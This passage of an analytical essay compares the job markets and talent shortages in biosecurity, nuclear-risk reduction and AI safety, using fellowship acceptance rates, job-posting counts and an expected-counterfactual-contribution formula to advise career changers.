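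Nobody seems to have published a count of people who move from the broad workforce into work on catastrophic risks. The closest evidence comes from *What Do Public Health Graduates Do and Where Do They Go?*, a study of Australian public health graduates. It reports that they take a wide range of jobs, many outside government, and cites earlier research in which students who took a master's degree in public health between 1989 and 1993 came from sixteen occupations. People evidently move in and out of public health, but these findings don't show how many go on to specialise in extreme risks.

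Looking only at successful specialists would give a misleading picture of how well this route works. Suppose 40 of the 160 people in Bakerlee's estimate had once worked in American health departments. They would make up a quarter of the field, but there would be only one of them for every 5,000 people who work in the departments today. To find out how well the route works, a researcher would have to follow a group of new health department employees who wanted to specialise, and count how many did so within five or ten years.

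The intention to specialise matters because most people in ordinary jobs may never consider specialising. *The Need for Biosecurity Education in Biotechnology Curricula* notes that most students who use biotechnology in the laboratory may never have the chance to take a biosecurity course. It adds that two well-known biosecurity fellowships for established professionals draw on people who have already shown interest in the subject. If those people later find specialist jobs, their earlier work may have helped, but so may their determination to enter the field.

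Public health is also only one starting point, and a manufacturing engineer may be more useful to a respirator project than an epidemiologist. For someone who wants to detect outbreaks, a job in wastewater monitoring or genomics still looks like sensible preparation. It provides a salary and useful work even if no specialist job opens up, though in the current market health departments may not be hiring either.

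## Comparing these fields with AI safety for a new entrant

People who suggest biology or the nuclear field to newcomers often do so because AI safety looks crowded. Thousands of beginners compete for training places in AI safety and then for far fewer jobs, but its employers also complain that they can't find experienced staff.

### Fellowships and what follows them

Most newcomers to AI safety research start with a fellowship, in which they spend a few months on a project with a mentor, usually for pay. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, reports that many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. The figure comes from the author's own research, which was unpublished at the time. Pivotal, which trains AI safety researchers as well as biodefence fellows, says that it accepts about 3 per cent of applicants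 and that comparable programmes accept between 1 and 5 per cent.

MATS, one of the best-known programmes, is less selective than that. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for summer 2026, an offer rate of 5.7 per cent. The rate was 6.4 per cent for applicants interested in experimental research, 3.8 per cent for policy and strategy, and 2.2 per cent for computing infrastructure, though they could choose several subjects.

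A single programme's acceptance rate understates an applicant's chances, because people can apply to several. Someone who applies to ten programmes that each accept 4 per cent of applicants has a 34 per cent chance of at least one place if the decisions are independent, but only a 4 per cent chance if all ten choose the same people. The real chance is between the two, because programmes look for similar qualities but reviewers have little time for each application and make some fairly random choices.

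Finding a job after a fellowship may be harder. The review projects that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026, which is more than the whole field employed. If the field keeps growing by 40 per cent a year from about 1,400 full-time equivalents, it will add about 560 posts over the next twelve months. Replacing one worker in ten would open another 140. That makes about 700 openings for at least 2,000 fellows, and more experienced people will take some of them.

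The published placement figures are much more encouraging. MATS says that 80 per cent of the alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and *Where do AI safety fellows go?* gives the same share for fellowships in general. But for 80 per cent of 2,000 fellows to find work in the field, it would need 1,600 openings. Either the share will fall, the field is larger than the estimate, or the total counts many people more than once. Some people do take several fellowships, including 13 in the same dataset who attended both MATS and SPAR, another research programme. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also warns that the 80 per cent figure may be unreliable, especially for short or remote programmes.

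When 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) asked 38 leaders of AI safety organisations how people could best prepare for a job, they most often named BlueDot Impact's introductory courses, followed by fellowships such as Talos and MATS. Anyone who follows this advice will compete with the same people at each step.

### Why employers with money hire so few beginners

The usual explanation is a lack of supervisors. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who explained that a senior researcher can guide only a few junior ones before the quality of the work suffers. An organisation with money but no spare supervisors therefore hires only people who can work alone, and prefers those a trusted colleague has worked with. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* likewise concludes that senior researchers and research managers are scarce, but it relies heavily on MATS's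 publications, so this is not independent confirmation. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* adds some support from separate interviews, in which employers mainly wanted people who could lead work without help.

METR, the AI evaluation nonprofit, offers the clearest example of an economic shortage. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that METR can raise the money it needs but that a lack of people limits its growth, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026). METR had 35 staff, wanted to become several times larger and was offering up to $503,000 a year. Yet on one day in June 2026 its public jobs page listed only three openings. METR may recruit privately, or it may be unable to absorb many people at once. Either way, a beginner can't apply for many jobs there, even though METR wants to grow.

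Some applicants doubt the whole explanation. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asks why organisations with money and hundreds of strong applicants don't create more posts. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that applicants with excellent credentials often lack the skills or knowledge a particular job needs, and that growing organisations struggle to manage more people. Nick answered that technology companies hired fast during the pandemic and trained people who weren't quite ready, because they really needed staff. A company with thousands of employees can take that risk more easily than a nonprofit with 35. Nick's stronger point is that funders could pay to train managers if a lack of them holds the field back.

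AI safety also lacks experienced people outside research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes heads of operations and chiefs of staff as especially hard to find. Many openings for generalists, in work such as operations and programme management, attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. The review also cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide which AI safety projects receive grants. Beginners do sometimes get into grantmaking, because foundations often choose a committed junior person over an experienced outsider, but there are so few posts that only a handful of beginners can enter each year.

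### Openings on one day in June 2026

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected every opening that eight AI safety organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Of the 69 jobs, four (6 per cent) were open to early-career applicants, and another 46 per cent had explicitly senior titles.

The 6 per cent depends on how a computer program sorted the advertisements. It counted a job as open to beginners if the title contained a word such as "intern" or "junior", or if the text asked for no more than two years' experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) explains that jobs with a plain title such as "Research Engineer" stayed unclassified, as did roughly half of the 69 jobs overall. Only 11 advertisements gave a number of years. A few employers with unclassified jobs might take a talented graduate, so the true share could be well above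 6 per cent. The program also treated every "manager" and "lead" as senior, which may overstate the demand for long experience.

The sample is small and uneven. According to AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026), 24 of the jobs were at Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, and 15 were at the Center for AI Safety. The count excluded AI companies and four organisations whose job pages the program could not read, including Redwood Research and GovAI. Anthropic's job board, however, had a similar share of early-career posts.

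Unadvertised jobs probably make the market look easier for beginners than it is. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) found relatively few entry-level or senior jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board, but noted that employers often look for very experienced people without advertising. Adding those searches to the June count would lower the share of jobs open to beginners, but not their number.

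A one-day count can't show a trend, but several of the newest training programmes also favour experienced people. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) listed three additions in early November. One is for senior security professionals, and another helps people with technical skills move into policy. The third, the Anthropic Residency, is aimed at professors, company founders and senior engineers, and does not require a background in machine learning. It pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for placements of up to six months. Funders and employers seem to be trying to increase the supply of senior people, as Nick suggested. If they succeed, the field may have more supervisors in a few years, but for now the new programmes give graduates little direct help.

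### Research tasks that AI can take over

AI may reduce the number of junior research jobs further. The organisations MATS interviewed expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, because AI systems would do more of it. Some teams already let AI agents write whole software features. Experienced engineers notice and correct badly designed code from these agents, but junior engineers often accept it, and others have to rewrite it later. The agents therefore make senior engineers more useful and make it harder to justify hiring beginners.

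Some safety research suits this kind of delegation. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) recommends giving AI systems tasks whose results anyone can check with a number, so that even an untrusted system can do them. One example is making a model more resistant to jailbreaks, the tricks that get it to ignore its safety rules. Researchers would still choose what to measure, work out how a system might cause harm and interpret surprising results. Anthropic similarly says it seeks senior people because choosing good research questions matters more as models improve.

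Junior researchers have often shown their ability on the well-defined tasks that AI can now take over. If employers stop hiring people for these tasks, beginners will have fewer chances to develop the judgement employers want, and the field's shortage of senior researchers could worsen.

The effect may be smaller than this suggests. MATS's interviewees still strongly preferred people who could run experiments quickly, though they predicted that this preference would fade. MATS had not formally checked how well its similar 2024 report had held up, according to a reply to a reader's question. AI could also help some beginners, since a fellow with a good idea can now test it without a team of engineers. But models have improved since the interviews in late 2025, so a student planning several years of training should probably not count on today's junior technical jobs still being available.

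Specialist biosecurity would face some of the same pressure, because AI agents can do part of the work of software engineers who analyse genetic sequences. Laboratories still need people to collect samples and run experiments, so their junior jobs may last longer.

### Other shortages with "AI" in the name

Companies that use AI also report a shortage, which is as easy to misread as the one in public health. Anthropic's *Claude Frontier Academy* (2026) announces $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 and close what it calls an "enterprise AI talent gap". These engineers will help businesses use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The first trainees come from companies such as Deloitte, Morgan Stanley and Novo Nordisk.

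The figure of 10,000 engineers, about seven times the estimated size of the whole AI safety field, is a training target set by a company that sells the product. It doesn't measure vacancies, and none of the engineers will be training for safety research, so the announcement is no evidence that AI safety organisations need more people.

The general market for engineers and the AI safety market affect each other mainly through pay. A good machine-learning engineer can work for a bank or for a safety organisation, and BlueDot Impact notes that small safety organisations can't match the salaries of big technology companies. A general shortage of engineers therefore makes it harder for safety organisations to recruit experienced people, but it doesn't give them the money or supervisors they need to take on junior staff.

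AI safety also has needs gaps. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reports that too few people have the skills to staff the independent auditors that several proposed laws would require. A bill in Massachusetts would have auditors check AI companies every year and assess their models for catastrophic risk about every four months. Most of these jobs will exist only if legislators pass the bills, but Illinois has already passed a milder law, so some demand is likely. If the Massachusetts bill passes, the needs gap could quickly become an economic shortage, because companies would have to pay for audits before many people had learned to do them.

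### The three fields side by side

| | Biology | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad workforce | 80,000 more staff needed in US state and local health departments (2021 estimate) | 13,100 more US nuclear power jobs at the 2031 peak (middle forecast) | No estimate of the gap; one company plans to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 |
| Catastrophic-risk-focused work | About 160 people full-time worldwide (2026) | No headcount | About 1,100 full-time equivalents (2025) |
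| Entry-level openings | 44 of 287 job-board postings in 2025 | No count | 4 of 69 openings at eight organisations on one day in June 2026 |

Only figures in the same row can be used to compare the fields' shortages, and even those comparisons require caution. Ranking the fields by the broad figures would be meaningless because one is a largely unfunded need, one is a forecast that depends on reactor projects, and one is a training target.

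The headcounts are easier to compare, although the AI figure uses a looser definition. They don't show whether employers are trying to hire. However, funders report a lack of project leaders in biosecurity, and AI safety employers report a lack of senior researchers and managers, so the two fields seem to be short of similar people. In nuclear-risk reduction, a lack of money is the more obvious problem.

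The job lists give no good reason to think that biosecurity is easier or harder to enter than AI safety. In the entry-level row, 15 per cent of biosecurity postings are clearly open to people with no experience, against 6 per cent in AI safety. But the biosecurity count extends well beyond catastrophic risk and covers a whole year, while the AI safety count covers one day and includes jobs that ask for up to two years' experience. The July 2026 list of 15 specialist biosecurity jobs is a fairer comparison. None of those jobs is labelled junior, but a list of 15 would contain no jobs for beginners about 40 per cent of the time even if beginners could apply for 6 per cent of biosecurity jobs, the same share as in AI safety. For nuclear-risk reduction there are only personal accounts, which describe very few openings.

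Comparing different rows leads to mistakes. Comparing the 80,000 missing health workers with the four openings in AI safety makes biology look desperate for people and AI look full. Biology would look just as full if the 10,000 AI engineers were compared with the handful of specialist biosecurity jobs open to beginners.

### What a newcomer can expect to add

A simple formula keeps the two rows apart:

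expected counterfactual contribution = *p* × (*v* − *n*)

Here *p* is the chance of getting a particular kind of post, *v* is the value of the person's work in it, and *n* is the value of the work the next-best candidate would have done there.

As an invented example, suppose biosecurity institutes advertise 10 junior posts in a year and 400 suitable people apply, each with the same chance. Then *p*, the chance of getting a post, is 2.5 per cent. If the person's work would be worth 100 points and the next-best candidate's 90, taking the post adds 10 points, so the expected contribution is 2.5 per cent of 10, or 0.25 points.

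Suppose instead that the applicant reads that health departments need 10,000 more staff and that 5,000 people will graduate in public health that year. Without looking up the number of biosecurity posts, they conclude that everyone can find a job.

| Method (invented numbers) | Chance of a post | Value added | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count specialist openings and applicants | 2.5% | 10 | 0.25 |
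| Infer the chance from the broad needs gap | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Also assume that the post would otherwise stay empty | 100% | 100 | 100 |

Even if the 10,000 figure is accurate, using the broad gap makes the estimate 40 times too high. People who believe in a general shortage will usually also assume that nobody else would do the job, which raises the error to a factor of 400.

The difference between *v* and *n* is often small when many people apply. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of ten applicants is on average 0.54 standard deviations better than the second best, but the best of 100 is only 0.36 better. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that even the best selection methods predict job performance only moderately well. If the correlation between scores and performance is 0.5, the top scorer out of 100 will on average outperform the runner-up by only 0.18 standard deviations.

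The difference is much larger when an employer would rather leave a post empty than lower its standards, because *n* is then zero. Suppose an experienced manager has a 30 per cent chance of getting a job that would otherwise stay vacant, and the work is again worth 100 points. The expected contribution is 30 points, 120 times that of the junior applicant. A shortage of senior staff is therefore a strong reason for an experienced person to apply, but a weak one for a graduate. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for, so a candidate who just meets the standard may not displace anyone.

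The formula leaves out some drawbacks and benefits. A junior employee takes up a supervisor's time, and where supervisors are scarce that could cancel much of the value of the work. But if the next-best candidate finds another useful job in the same field, the person hired in effect adds more than *v* − *n*. What applicants would do otherwise also matters, since a year spent on applications takes time from other work even if it ends in a job.

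### Starting a project instead of applying for a job

A founder doesn't take a post from another applicant, so the formula needs different terms. The founder may still duplicate a project that someone else would have started, and a grant to one project may leave less for another. The expected contribution is the chance of getting funded, multiplied by the difference between what the project is expected to add and what the funder would have achieved with the same money elsewhere.

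Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a founder has a 10 per cent chance of getting funded. A funded project has a 20 per cent chance of success, success is worth 1,000 points, and there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody else would have achieved the same result anyway. The project, if funded, should then add 0.2 × 0.7 × 1,000 = 140 points. If the funder's next choice would have added 60, the difference is 80, and the founder's expected contribution is 10 per cent of that, or 8 points. That is 32 times the figure for the junior biosecurity post.

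The result depends heavily on the chance of success. If that chance is 5 per cent instead of 20, the project should add only 35 points, less than the alternative, and the founder's expected contribution becomes −2.5. A beginner who persuades a funder to back a weak project can therefore do harm by using up money, unless the funder has more money than good projects.

The three fields differ in how many founders they need. Biosecurity funders are actively looking for project leaders. In AI safety, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that there are too few founders, although its author suspects the field could use more. About 10 per cent of MATS alumni have helped start AI safety companies or nonprofits that are still active, and MATS added a track for founders in autumn 2026. In nuclear-risk reduction, funders already turn away promising proposals, so a new project is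 unlikely to be funded and, if it is, may displace another good one.

### Three people choosing a field

An epidemiology graduate who wants to reduce the risk of a catastrophic pandemic might look first at state health departments, because they report a need for more than 2,500 epidemiologists. The graduate's chances depend on how many of those posts states plan to fill. In wastewater surveillance, for example, they planned to fill only five, and former CDC staff may be applying for them too. Specialist biosecurity employers have even fewer openings. If the graduate has a 20 per cent chance of a wastewater job and a 2 per cent chance of a specialist one (both figures invented), the specialist job has to reduce the risk more than ten times as much to be the better one to pursue. It might, if the wastewater programme tests only for familiar germs, but the health department job is also good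 preparation for specialist work later.

The same graduate can apply to AI safety programmes without giving up biology. MATS's new biosecurity track is about preventing AI from causing a biological catastrophe. Such programmes may value someone who understands how outbreaks spread, particularly if most other applicants come from computing. In the formula, that would raise both *p* and the difference between *v* and *n*. This knowledge would not create a job at the end of the programme, so the graduate should ask where earlier fellows found work.

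For a nuclear engineer, the broad shortage matters mainly because it makes leaving the industry less risky. Power companies are hiring, so an engineer who tries something else can probably return. But an engineer who wants to reduce the risk from nuclear weapons needs to know how many inspectors the IAEA can afford, and whether any of the few organisations working on arms control has money for a technical specialist. The chance of getting a post may be low, but the engineer could add a lot if the other candidates studied politics and the job requires someone who knows how to detect hidden plutonium production.

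An engineer with a long record of leading technical teams has options in AI safety that a new graduate does not. The Anthropic Residency considers senior engineers with no experience of machine learning, and BlueDot Impact found that employers accept strong achievements from other fields. Someone who has dealt with nuclear regulators might also suit an AI auditing organisation, once legislators create the demand. A recent graduate in nuclear engineering would not benefit from the reported shortage of senior AI safety researchers, and would compete for fellowships with thousands of other beginners, many of whom already know how to train and test AI models.

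Generalists receive the most confusing advice, because AI safety organisations often say they are short of generalists. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026), a freelance web designer, describes acting on that message by spending about six months volunteering for two AI safety organisations, taking courses and going to events. Career advisers and people at a conference said the field needed Marais's skills, but by June 2026 Marais had some promising leads and no paid contract. One commenter replied that people should say the field lacks highly skilled generalists, rather than generalists in general.

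That fits *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, an interview study which suggests that the field may have enough motivated junior generalists but is short of senior professionals. Some interviewees thought a good senior manager could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, whereas management experience takes years to acquire. By contrast, the review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that jobs recruiting and training people for the field require a knowledge of organisations and priorities that outsiders can't pick up from a reading group. A young generalist should get management experience wherever it is available if the interviewees are right, but working inside the field early on matters more if the review is.

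Whether a junior generalist should seek an operations job in AI safety now or gain experience elsewhere first could depend heavily on when the most important decisions about AI will be made. To use invented numbers, the generalist might have a 1 per cent chance of getting a job now and add 5 points of value in it, for an expected contribution of 0.05 points. After five years of running operations at an ordinary company, the chance might be 20 per cent and the value added 60 points, for an expected contribution of 12 points. Someone who thinks the most important decisions will come within three years would put little weight on the later figure, while someone who expects the work to continue for decades would probably prefer to wait. The experience would also be useful in biosecurity, which has operations jobs too, and in nuclear policy if funding recovers.
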